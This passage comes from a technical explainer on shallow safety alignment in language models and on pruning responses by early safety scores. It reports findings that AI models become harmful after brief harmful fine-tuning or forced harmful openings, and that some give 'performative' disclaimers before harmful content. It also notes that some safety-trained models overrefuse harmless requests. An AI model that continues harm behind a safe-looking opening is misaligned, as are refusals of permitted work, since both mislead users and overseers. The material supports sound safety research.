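These figures are for a survivor picked at random, but a real system finishes the survivors and returns the one with the highest final score. Suppose it starts 16 responses and prunes them once, with the pass rates above. The chance of a harmful output then depends on how late harm affects the final score. The table gives that chance with pruning and with full best-of-16.

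| Final score | Case 1, pruned | Case 1, full | Case 2, pruned | Case 2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every safe response above every harmful one | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 1.2% | Under 0.001% |
| Detects early failures but rates late failures like safe responses | 7.7% | 7.7% | 53% | 33% |
| Ranks late failures above safe responses | 52% | 56% | 99% | Over 99% |

With a perfect final score, the output is harmful only if no safe response survives. That is very unlikely in case 1. In case 2 it happens about once in 80 requests, so the final score undoes nearly all of the damage.

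If the final score misses late harm, it selects late failures in proportion to their share of the surviving responses. In case 1 pruning makes no difference, because it keeps safe responses and late failures at the same rate and the final score would have removed the early failures anyway. A developer who compared pruning only with a random draw might blame pruning for a problem that full best-of-N also has. In case 2 pruning adds harm, because it removes more than half of the safe responses before the final selection.

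In the worst of the three cases, late failures get higher final scores than other responses. Pruning then helps very slightly, by cutting a few of them. This could happen if the reward model rewards both a polite warning and giving users what they asked for. More candidates would make the output more dangerous, because only one late failure has to survive.

Final scorers make mistakes on finished text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a trained judge on hard problems where 83% of the answers were wrong. The judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 89% of the time, but its estimated chance of an answer being correct averaged 28%, when only 17% were correct. It had been calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty, and the calibration didn't hold on the hard problems. A safety scorer calibrated on ordinary requests could likewise be too lenient when most of the responses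 it scores are harmful.

Overconfidence can also lead a system to keep too few survivors. Park and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent responses needed for a chance C that at least one succeeds, when each succeeds with probability p:

number needed = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a 99% chance of at least one safe response, case 1 needs three survivors and case 2 needs eight. If a scorer gave each survivor a 95% chance of being safe, the formula would give only two as the number needed, and in case 2 the real chance that at least one was safe would be 71%. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, a small language model solved 47.6% of problems with the best of 64 attempts. When uncalibrated scores set the number of attempts, the system made about one attempt per problem and solved 22.8%. With calibrated scores, it used 64% of the full number of attempts and solved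 46.2%.

These calculations assume that responses fail independently. If they did, eight survivors from case 1 would all be harmful about once in 13 million requests. But the responses answer the same request and come from the same model, so whatever makes one fail late may affect the others. If one risky request in 100 contained a manipulation that made every survivor end harmfully, at least 1% of outputs would be harmful whether the system kept eight survivors or 800, because the final selection would have no safe response to choose.

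Beam search makes shared faults more likely, because its survivors can have the same opening. In the procedure with 16 beams, the system keeps four and branches each into four. If the four best at the next check all descend from one beam, the next 16 will all begin with the same text. If that text contains a warning that ends with a promise to explain the method anyway, all 16 will continue from that promise.

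## Why safety training concentrates in the opening words

In shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. This could help responses that become unsafe later survive early pruning. Qi and colleagues named the pattern in June 2024. Other researchers had already noticed similar token-by-token patterns, but Qi and colleagues connected them to several known safety failures, and most later work starts from their measurements.

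### The 2024 measurements

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

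The table shows the proportion of harmful responses for each opening phrase in the forced-refusal test mentioned earlier, and adds the results for Gemma.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base model | Gemma-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
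| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Without a forced opening, the chat versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so five words were enough to make a base model almost as safe as a chat version. This is probably because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and base models learn this from ordinary writing.

After "I apologize", about one response in seven was still harmful, but adding "but I cannot" cut this to one or two in a hundred. People often help after apologising but seldom after saying they can't. Two openings that a reward model scores as equally polite and cautious can therefore carry quite different risks of a harmful response.

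The researchers also measured how much safety training had changed the models' predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

KL divergence = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. If the two models give every token the same probability, the result is 0. With two possible tokens, the result is 1.76 if the chat model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%. It is 0.02 if the chat model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 50% each.

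Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence along harmful answers that another model had written, so it measures how differently the chat model and its base model would continue an answer that was already harmful. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, where the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, shows a similar decline. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones. The later divergence may have little to do with safety, because KL divergence does not distinguish changes in style from changes in safety. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the trained one, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

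The strongest evidence that the first tokens matter comes from fine-tuning experiments. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a constraint that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and restricted later tokens much less. The harmful rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

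### When the opening is harmful

The reverse case can also be tested by forcing a safety-trained model to continue from harmful text. Without that text, the chat models almost always refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, so the model's safety depended heavily on starting with a refusal.

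These results show what a model does after a bad opening, but not how often it produces one by itself. Bad openings may be very rare in ordinary use, but if one response in 1,000 lacked the usual refusal, a pruning batch of 1,000 would contain at least one such response 63% of the time. Qi and colleagues found that repeated sampling under varied settings led Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful output on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Most responses of this kind fail early, and an early score is best suited to detecting such failures.

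### Why training stops at the opening

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to three features of safety training.

People who write example refusals put the refusal first, so the examples include almost no responses that begin to give harmful instructions and then stop. Models trained on these examples open their refusals in very uniform ways. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, 96% of its refusals began "I cannot fulfill" and 4% began "I apologize".

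Many training methods also penalise a model for diverging from the model it started as, to preserve its general abilities. This penalty adds up over tokens. In an invented example, making the first token much more likely to begin a refusal might add 1.76 units of KL divergence, after which the base model would already continue the refusal, adding nothing more. A change that added 0.5 units at each of 300 tokens would add 150. If both changes made the model's usual responses equally safe, training would favour the one with the smaller penalty.

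Early tokens also have a large influence on everything after them, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole response. Qi and colleagues give an extreme example. The probability of a harmful response is a product:

P(harmful response) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful response is the probability that it starts the response multiplied by the probability that it completes it once started. If training reduces the first probability to 0, the model never gives the harmful response in normal use, even if it would always complete one that had already been started. When training scores only the responses that the model itself generates, a model that always refuses immediately is never penalised for how it would have continued a harmful response.

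The habit of refusing first is partly a choice of training data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most responses in one safety dataset combine a stock refusal with an explanation. They fine-tuned base models on 256 such examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only where the refusal appeared or leaving it out. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Position of the refusal in the training examples | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that sound risky |
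|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2% | 39% |
| Middle | 3% | 58% |
| End | 2% | 60% |
| Left out, explanation only | 2% | 71% |

Models trained only on explanations refused far fewer harmless requests and were about as safe on this test. On a second set of harmful requests, they complied 6% of the time, compared with 2% for models trained to refuse first. So safety doesn't require a stock refusal at the start. But in Kim and Kim's example, the model trained on explanations opens with a warning that the act is illegal and dangerous, and never plainly declines. If many safe responses open like this, it may be harder to use an early score to tell them from responses that open with a similar warning but turn harmful later.

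### What the training gradients show

Two theoretical papers from 2026 derive shallow safety alignment from the gradient, the direction and size of the change training makes to a model.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the expected harm of a response given its text so far. If every finished response is either safe or harmful, this is 1 − V, where V is the true forecast of safety described earlier. Young's formula is easiest to follow for a choice between two tokens, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p:

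training signal = chance of reaching the choice × p × (1 − p) × (expected harm after A − expected harm after B)

Suppose a model is equally likely to open with agreement or refusal, and that 96% of responses that open with agreement turn out harmful, compared with 4% of those that open with refusal. The model always reaches this choice, and the difference in expected harm is 0.92, so the signal is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.23. Once a response will be equally harmful whatever comes next, that difference is 0, and so is the signal. Young calls the position by which harm is settled the harm horizon, and proves that tokens after it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

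The same analysis shows how much each token contributes to the variation in harm between responses. In this example, the choice of opening accounts for about 85% of the variation. Young also derives a limit on how far training moves the model's predictions at each position, which is lower where a token has less effect on harm. This matches the decline in KL divergence that Qi and colleagues measured.

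The theorem applies only where the opening determines whether a response is harmful. In a late failure, something after the opening determines this, so training can in principle correct the problem, though perhaps very slowly. If one response in 1,000 reaches a point where its safety depends on a single evenly balanced choice, the signal from that choice is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.00025, about a thousandth of the signal from the opening in the earlier example.

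The reward model also has to detect harm when it occurs. Young takes the measure of harm as given, but warns that a reward model may have its own harm horizon as an artefact of its training. The experiments with shortened responses showed that a reward model can do well on benchmarks even if it has learned only from the openings of responses. If such a model supplied the reward, harm at token 300 might produce no training signal, even though it would be just as real to the user.

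Later text can be safe even without a training signal, because the base model may already continue safely after a good opening. Training can also change later predictions as a side effect, since the same weights produce every token. Young shows that beyond the harm horizon such changes are unrelated to harm. This is another reason not to treat the 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B as evidence of deep safety training.

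*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pattern to how predictable refusals are. When a model trains on an example refusal, tokens it already considers likely change it less. Training raises each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. After "I cannot fulfill your", a base model already gives "request" a high probability, so training on that word changes the model very little.

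Lyu and colleagues tested this on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5 for both kinds of response. Their theorem assumes that this probability gets close to 1. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum, so the measurements support a weaker signal at later tokens, but not one that nearly disappears as in the theorem.

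The two explanations lead to different expectations for newer methods that train on long refusals with advice specific to the request. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that this training could still change later tokens, because such refusals contain many unpredictable words. Young's reasoning implies that those tokens would receive no signal if the response was certain to be safe anyway. Under OpenAI's safe-completion approach, whether an answer is harmful may depend on details well past the opening. Both explanations suggest that safe-completion training should affect tokens further into a response, but neither paper tested it.

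### Reasoning models decide early and refuse late

Llama-2 and Gemma start their answers immediately, whereas a reasoning model has two openings, one at the start of the reasoning and one at the start of the answer.

Before such a model has written any reasoning, its internal state often predicts whether it will refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from each model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. A classifier that saw only the token itself did little better than chance.

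An ordinary reward model reads only the text, so when responses are pruned early, it can't use most of the available information. A scorer that reads the language model's internal state, as STOP does in mathematics, might be able to.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off 20% of the way through and generated eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement between the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the proportion that refused. This is 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight agree. The average was below 0.2 in every model, and a 95% to 5% split would give 0.19. The later reasoning often looked like deliberation, but about 74% of its apparent changes of decision came when the outcome was already almost certain. A reward model that scored the text of such reasoning could reward a careful discussion of risk that had no effect on the answer.

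These results support scoring a response early to predict whether the model will refuse, but they don't show whether a response that begins as a refusal stays safe to the end.

Strong refusal activity appears later than the first sign of the decision. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six Qwen reasoning models. Their internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests throughout the reasoning. But the activity that favours refusal words over compliance words was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer. It was also concentrated there when reasoning was switched off.

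Weng and colleagues also compared 18 base models with their trained versions. The base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and training didn't consistently improve this ability. But in all 18 pairs, training strengthened the part of the network that turns the distinction into refusal words. However, a model is unlikely to write "I cannot" in the middle of its reasoning, so a measure based on refusal words would tend to be low there anyway.

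*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in reasoning models with poor safety records, a refusal score based on internal activity dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop. So a model's reasoning can show signs of an intention to refuse that does not carry over into its answer, and a check during the reasoning might come before the drop.

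Some training methods for reasoning models rely on the opening by design. According to *ThinkSafe* (2026), SafePath adds a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning and leaves the rest unsupervised. Another method trains models to refuse immediately, without reasoning. After this training, the small model Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution.

### Training models to recover

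If models continue harmful text because their training included no examples of stopping partway, such examples can be added. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the refusal came at the start, as usual, and otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The text reads oddly where a harmful sentence breaks off and a refusal begins, but it covers a situation that ordinary examples leave out. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

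After this training, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5%, depending on how much harmful text came first. The model's predictions at later tokens also differed more from the base model's than before. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The method didn't fully protect the model against later fine-tuning on harmful data.

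Young's theory suggests why recovery training works and when it may work less well. A penalty for failing to recover provides a training signal even after the response's harmfulness is already determined. In the idealised solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of recovery. If a model has a 1% chance of recovering, adding 4.6 raises that chance to 50%, but if its chance is 0.01%, the same addition raises it to only about 1%. A model deep into a harmful answer may therefore need a much stronger penalty, which would move it further from its base model and could reduce its other abilities.

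Training on bad openings also transfers only partly to harm that begins later. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and measured how often it continued harmful text. The harmful text came at the start of the response in one test and after part of a refusal in the other.

| Training examples | Harmful text at the start: 25 tokens | 100 tokens | Harmful text partway through a refusal: 25 tokens | 100 tokens |
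|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harm at varied points | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With ordinary training, starting with a refusal gave the model almost no protection once harmful text appeared. Recovery training on openings helped in both tests, but it left the model more vulnerable partway through a refusal. Training on harmful text at varied points largely removed that weakness. This is the most relevant evidence here on late failures, but the researchers supplied the harmful text, and a model might be more or less likely to abandon a harmful passage it had started itself.

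Other methods try to make recovery less dependent on particular examples. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suppress a model's internal refusal signal at random points during training and teach it to refuse anyway. They report about 95% fewer successful attacks across four model families, and say Qi and colleagues' method works less well against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Bach and colleagues instead penalise tokens that the base model still favours in harmful contexts, and report reductions of 48% to 98%. Both groups tested deliberate attacks, so their results don't show how often late failures occur in ordinary use.

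### Good openings and weak protection later

Gu and colleagues argue that shallow safety alignment can help defenders as well as attackers, because both can use the influence of a response's opening words. Their defence sets the first token of each response to one that commonly begins the model's refusals.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before it replies. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rate of safe replies across five multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but refusals of harmless requests on one test also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even in the model without this training. An early score taken just after such a decision would therefore have a good basis for predicting the reply.

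For models without this kind of training, the opening gives useful information but leaves a gap. The rate of late failures can be written as a product:

late failures = chance of a safe opening × chance that harmful text starts later × chance that the model continues it

A refusal at the start lowers the second factor, which is why early scores can help. Ordinary safety training seems to lower the third much less. Suppose that nearly every response opens safely and that harmful text starts later in 2% of them. If the model continues such text 80% of the time, about 1.6% of responses are late failures. If recovery training cuts the 80% to 5%, late failures fall to 0.1%. The 2% is invented, but the 80% and 5% are close to Lyu and colleagues' results for harm partway through a refusal.

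Pruning can only choose responses whose openings make trouble less likely. It can't make a model better at recovering from trouble. It also needs the openings to differ. If 96 of 100 responses begin with the same three words, a score taken at that point can't distinguish between them, so any cuts among those 96 would be arbitrary. The ones kept would be just as likely to fail late as the ones removed.

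## How often a safe opening is followed by harm

The last two factors in that product combine to give the chance that a response turns harmful, given that it opened safely. Published figures that bear on this chance range from about 1% to 90%. Much of the spread depends on whether someone has fine-tuned the model on harmful data after its safety training.

### Refusals that turned harmful

The highest figures come from Tian and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, on 300 harmful programming requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave the fine-tuned model 110 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and grouped the requests by how likely the model was to begin with a refusal.

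| Initial chance of a refusal | Requests | Began with a refusal, then turned harmful | Proportion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 | 76% | 65% to 85% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 | 69% | 51% to 82% |

The proportion falls as the model becomes more likely to start by refusing, but the groups are small and the intervals overlap, so the trend may be due to chance. Even when the model was almost certain to start by refusing, it went on to produce harmful content for more than two thirds of the requests.

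In the study's main tests, another language model rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. This standard is fairly strict because it includes responses that engage with the request without clearly severe harm. The researchers checked a random half of the judgments by hand and agreed with every decision about whether a response was harmful.

For the one altered model tested, an opening refusal was poor evidence of a safe ending. But the results come from 110 different requests, whereas pruning compares rival responses to the same request, so they don't show whether a response that opens with a refusal ends better than a rival that complies at once.

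Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rival responses to one request open with a refusal, and that the 69% also applies to them. Then 619 of the 900 turn harmful, and the other 100 responses are harmful from the start. Pruning those 100 lowers the harmful proportion only from 72% to 69%, and raises the proportion that turn harmful after a refusal from 62% to 69%. All 281 safe responses survive, so final scoring could still select a safe one if harmful endings lowered the score.

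### Different harmful data, different openings

Fine-tuning on harmful data can make opening refusals rare. When Tian and colleagues used 300 general harmful examples instead of programming ones, the same model's chance of opening with a refusal fell from 0.86 to 0.05. Across five models, the chance fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Most of the resulting failures would therefore occur early in the response.

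The two experiments used different requests, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But they suggest that fine-tuning the same model on two harmful datasets of the same size can produce very different openings. Knowing that a model has had harmful fine-tuning isn't enough to predict whether its failures will come early or late in a response.

Tian and colleagues also tested ways to protect a model during harmful fine-tuning. One method kept the model's first-token predictions close to those of the original model. Two others added training on a refusal, one using only the first token and the other the whole text. The table gives the average proportion of harmful responses on three sets of requests for malicious code.

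| Protection during harmful fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no harmful fine-tuning | 21.5% | 52.0% |
| No protection | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| First-token predictions kept close to the original | 28.5% | 71.9% |
| The same, plus training on the first token of a refusal | 79.2% | 61.7% |
| The same, plus training on a whole refusal | 14.6% | 23.1% |

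Training on the whole refusal worked much better than training on its first token alone. In the Qwen model, adding the first token led to far more harmful responses than leaving it out. But each result comes from a single training run, and the published figures don't show how the harmful responses opened, so some may have been harmful from the start.

### When choosing refusals helps, and when it backfires

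Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with only ten examples. Both versions then gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. To test whether these versions could finish a refusal that the original model had started, the researchers cut the original model's refusals to various lengths and made the fine-tuned models continue them.

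Even when forced to begin with 50 tokens of refusal, the altered models gave unsafe responses about half as often as they did with no forced opening. Instructions to behave safely helped only a little. By contrast, a few words of refusal stopped most harmful responses in the Llama-2 base model. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but harmful fine-tuning seems able to make a model less likely to complete a refusal than one never trained to refuse.

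Halving the harm would still make a refusal opening worth choosing. Let r be the proportion of responses that open with a refusal, a the chance of harm after a refusal, and b the chance of harm after any other opening. Then:

overall chance of harm = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The overall chance of harm always lies between a and b. Keeping only the refusals changes that chance to a, which lowers it if a is smaller than b and raises it if a is larger. For the models that Leong and colleagues altered, a was about half the overall figure. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger a in an altered version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where harm followed 65% of refusal openings, against 56% overall. The unaltered model's figures were 3.7% and 8.7%.

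### Warnings before harmful reasoning

Some safe openings are disclaimers rather than outright refusals. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted disclaimers in the written reasoning of four open models. They started with 1,018 pieces of reasoning that an earlier project had rated harmful or partly harmful. People labelled 691 sentences by their role in the reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931.

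They found 678 disclaimers that accompanied harmful content, or about two for every three pieces of reasoning. A statement that an activity is illegal is labelled as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as "performative safety" if harmful content follows. A score taken right after the statement can't reflect that difference.

In about 70% of the cases that reached harmful planning or instructions, the five preceding sentences contained neither safety language nor an attempt to justify helping. Either could still have appeared earlier, since the average piece of reasoning was 56 sentences long.

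These counts don't show how often a disclaimer leads to harm, because Kakkar and colleagues left out reasoning that the earlier project had rated safe. The 678 harmful continuations would be a rate of 68% if the four models had written 1,000 similar disclaimers in total, but 0.7% if they had written 100,000. The counts also describe reasoning, which may differ from the answer that follows it.

### How many harmful responses open safely

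A much larger collection of responses gives a lower figure. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) trained a harm detector on 478,532 responses from several language models. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm.

That 2.2% is the proportion of harmful responses that open safely, which isn't the same as the proportion of safe openings that turn harmful. The published totals allow a rough calculation of the second figure:

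3,122 / (333,811 safe responses + 3,122 late failures) = 0.9%

This includes responses to harmless requests, which are likely to stay safe. Among responses to requests the researchers classed as harmful, the figure could be at most about 2.5%.

Both percentages depend on the mix of requests and models that Lenin and colleagues chose, so neither is a natural rate. The researchers used models with reduced safety training to supply compliant harmful answers. Such models tend to start answering immediately, so their failures come early. A model that usually refuses might produce fewer harmful responses overall, but a larger share of them might begin safely. In a second collection that the researchers built later, 51.2% of unsafe responses opened safely, but they deliberately included many such responses to correct the detector.

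The correction was necessary partly because almost every unsafe response in the first collection was harmful from its first token, so the detector could do well by judging only the request. When it had to judge one safe and one unsafe response to the same request, it got both right for only 13.9% of pairs. A reward model trained on similar data could have the same weakness, even if the developer chose carefully when to score each response.

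The 2.2% may seem to conflict with the Alibaba study mentioned at the start because the two measure the start of harm differently. The Alibaba study looked for the first harmful word, which was rarely among the first ten words. Lenin and colleagues define the start of harm as the beginning of the passage that makes the response unsafe, which can include an agreement to help.

Two other detector studies show how much the definition matters. *From Judgment to Interference* labelled individual words and found that the harmful ones were spread roughly evenly through harmful responses. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first explicitly risky token in 300 responses, and two existing detectors tended to intervene before that token. The study attributes this to oversensitivity to keywords. Some early alarms might also have been reasonable predictions, if the response already included an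 agreement to help.

A better measurement would take a random set of safe openings and have the model continue each one many times. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes part of this procedure. Its researchers wanted to find where harm begins, so they generated several continuations from each point in a response and had another model judge them. They warn that a high proportion of continuations may be unsafe even when the text so far is harmless. But they used only responses they already knew to be unsafe or borderline, so the results are little guide to safe openings in general.

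### Bad starts that end in a refusal

Some responses instead start to comply and then refuse. Early pruning would tend to discard these, which would be a mistake if the ending was safe.

Changes of course partway through seem to be rare in short text responses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven unaltered open models and found that 31 (0.36%) had begun by complying. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so the count leaves out any change that would have come later.

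Late refusals may be more common in agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents based on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. They also added up to 200,000 tokens of extra text to test the effect of a long context. In a small percentage of refusals, the agent used at least one tool first. These late refusals made up a larger share of all refusals when the context was long, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

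Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that an agent may be willing to run a search for a harmful task but not to take the harmful step itself, such as posting on social media. If so, the early steps make the outcome look more harmful than it turns out to be. But an agent that refuses late may still have caused harm, because a tool call can have effects before the agent stops. Pruning the attempt can't undo a message the agent has already sent, whereas discarding a text response wastes only the computation used to generate it.

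In this experiment, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without the extra text and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it, while its performance on harmless tasks roughly halved. The researchers think something other than safety training may have triggered some of these refusals.

### Unaltered models

Howard and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that ordinary models keep to their refusals. Their method treats a model's most likely response as a refusal if its opening matches a list of known refusal phrases. Three other models then judged whether each response was a refusal. At least 98.1% of the responses that weren't refusals didn't match the list, which implies that no more than 1.9% of them opened like a refusal. Some of that 1.9% may have been harmless, because a response can decline part of a request and safely answer the rest.

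The same experiment shows that responses to one request can differ. The researchers generated ten responses to each request at a sampling temperature of 2.0, a high setting that makes less likely tokens more common. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests it would normally refuse then received at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. If such a response is harmful and the others remain refusals to the end, early pruning should make the output safer.

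These models had between about 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. The 128-token limit also applies here, so a response that gives a warning for 200 tokens and then becomes harmful would look safe in this test.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often safe openings turn harmful in unaltered frontier models, or in responses of a thousand tokens or more. The nearest measurement is in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which tested a group of models that included Claude Opus 4.6. Across the group, the models complied fully in 17% of responses to harmful requests and partly in 4%. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on.

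The study doesn't report the order of the text in those responses. A partly compliant response could refuse first and help later, or the reverse, and a fully compliant one could open with a long warning. Late failures could therefore make up from 0% to 21% of the responses.

Measurements support the worry about safe openings for models that someone has fine-tuned on harmful data or altered in a similar way, and even then the result depends on the data. The evidence comes mostly from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For unaltered open models, the available figures suggest that short refusals rarely turn harmful, but they are weaker evidence about responses that open with a warning and never refuse. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have the most reason to test for late failures before pruning responses, because they may not know how the customers' data has changed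 the models' refusals.

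## Pruning inside training

When a developer prunes only to choose an answer, a late failure that survives spoils that one answer. If the developer trains on the surviving responses, the next model becomes more likely to write responses that fail late. The developer may then sample from that model, prune and train again, so a small selection advantage for these responses can grow from round to round.

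### Three rounds of selection

Suppose one response in 1,000 is a late failure, and a faulty reward model ranks late failures above all other responses. Best-of-16 then returns a late failure for 1.6% of requests. If the developer trains a new model that copies those outputs exactly and repeats the procedure, the rate rises to 22.6% in the second round and 98.3% in the third.

That is a worst case. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a milder kind of selection, in which a higher reward makes a response more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. With many candidates in each choice, one round changes the share of each kind of response as follows:

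new share = old share × e^reward ÷ (average of e^reward over all responses)

If people would prefer one kind of response to another 60% of the time, its e^reward is 1.5 times as large.

The table applies this formula to a mix of 70% safe responses, 10% late failures and 20% early failures. The weights (e^reward) are invented. Safe responses have a weight of 1 and early failures 0.25. Late failures have a weight of 1 if their openings score the same as those of safe responses, and 1.5 if they score somewhat higher. In the last case, the system also scores finished responses, which halves the weight of both kinds of failure.

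| What counts in selection | Share of responses | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scores only, late failures open as well as safe responses | Late failures | 10% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| | All harmful | 30% | 17.6% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Early scores only, late failures open better | Late failures | 10% | 16.7% | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| | All harmful | 30% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
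| The same openings, with finished responses also scored | Late failures | 10% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| | All harmful | 30% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

In the first case, late failures level off at 12.5%, their share of the responses that open safely. This follows a theorem by Ferbach and colleagues that repeated selection converges on the highest-reward responses in their original relative proportions.

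The second case is more worrying because harm falls at first. A developer who measured harm after one round would see it fall from 30% to 22%, but by the third round it is higher than at the start, and after enough rounds nearly every response would be a late failure. Final scoring reverses this only if its penalty for late failures outweighs the advantage they gain from their openings. Here it does, since 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1. If the final score reduced the weight of late failures by only a quarter, their weight would be 1.125, still higher than that of safe responses.

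Mixing in older data limits the drift. If half of each round's training data in the second case came from the original model, late failures would level off at about 19%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that such mixing keeps the model within a bounded distance of its starting point. Their theory assumes that each new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly. In their experiments, which used simple synthetic data and small images, repeated selection amplified the scorer's biases. A follow-up, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), finds that when selection runs against what users want, the reward they receive may oscillate and move away from its maximum.

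### How ARRoL prunes rollouts

Fine-tuning on selected outputs treats every survivor as an example to imitate. Reinforcement learning also makes low-reward attempts less likely, so a late failure that survives pruning can still teach the model something useful. These attempts are called rollouts. In a common method, GRPO, the model makes a group of rollouts for the same problem, and each gets an advantage:

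advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes every token of a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

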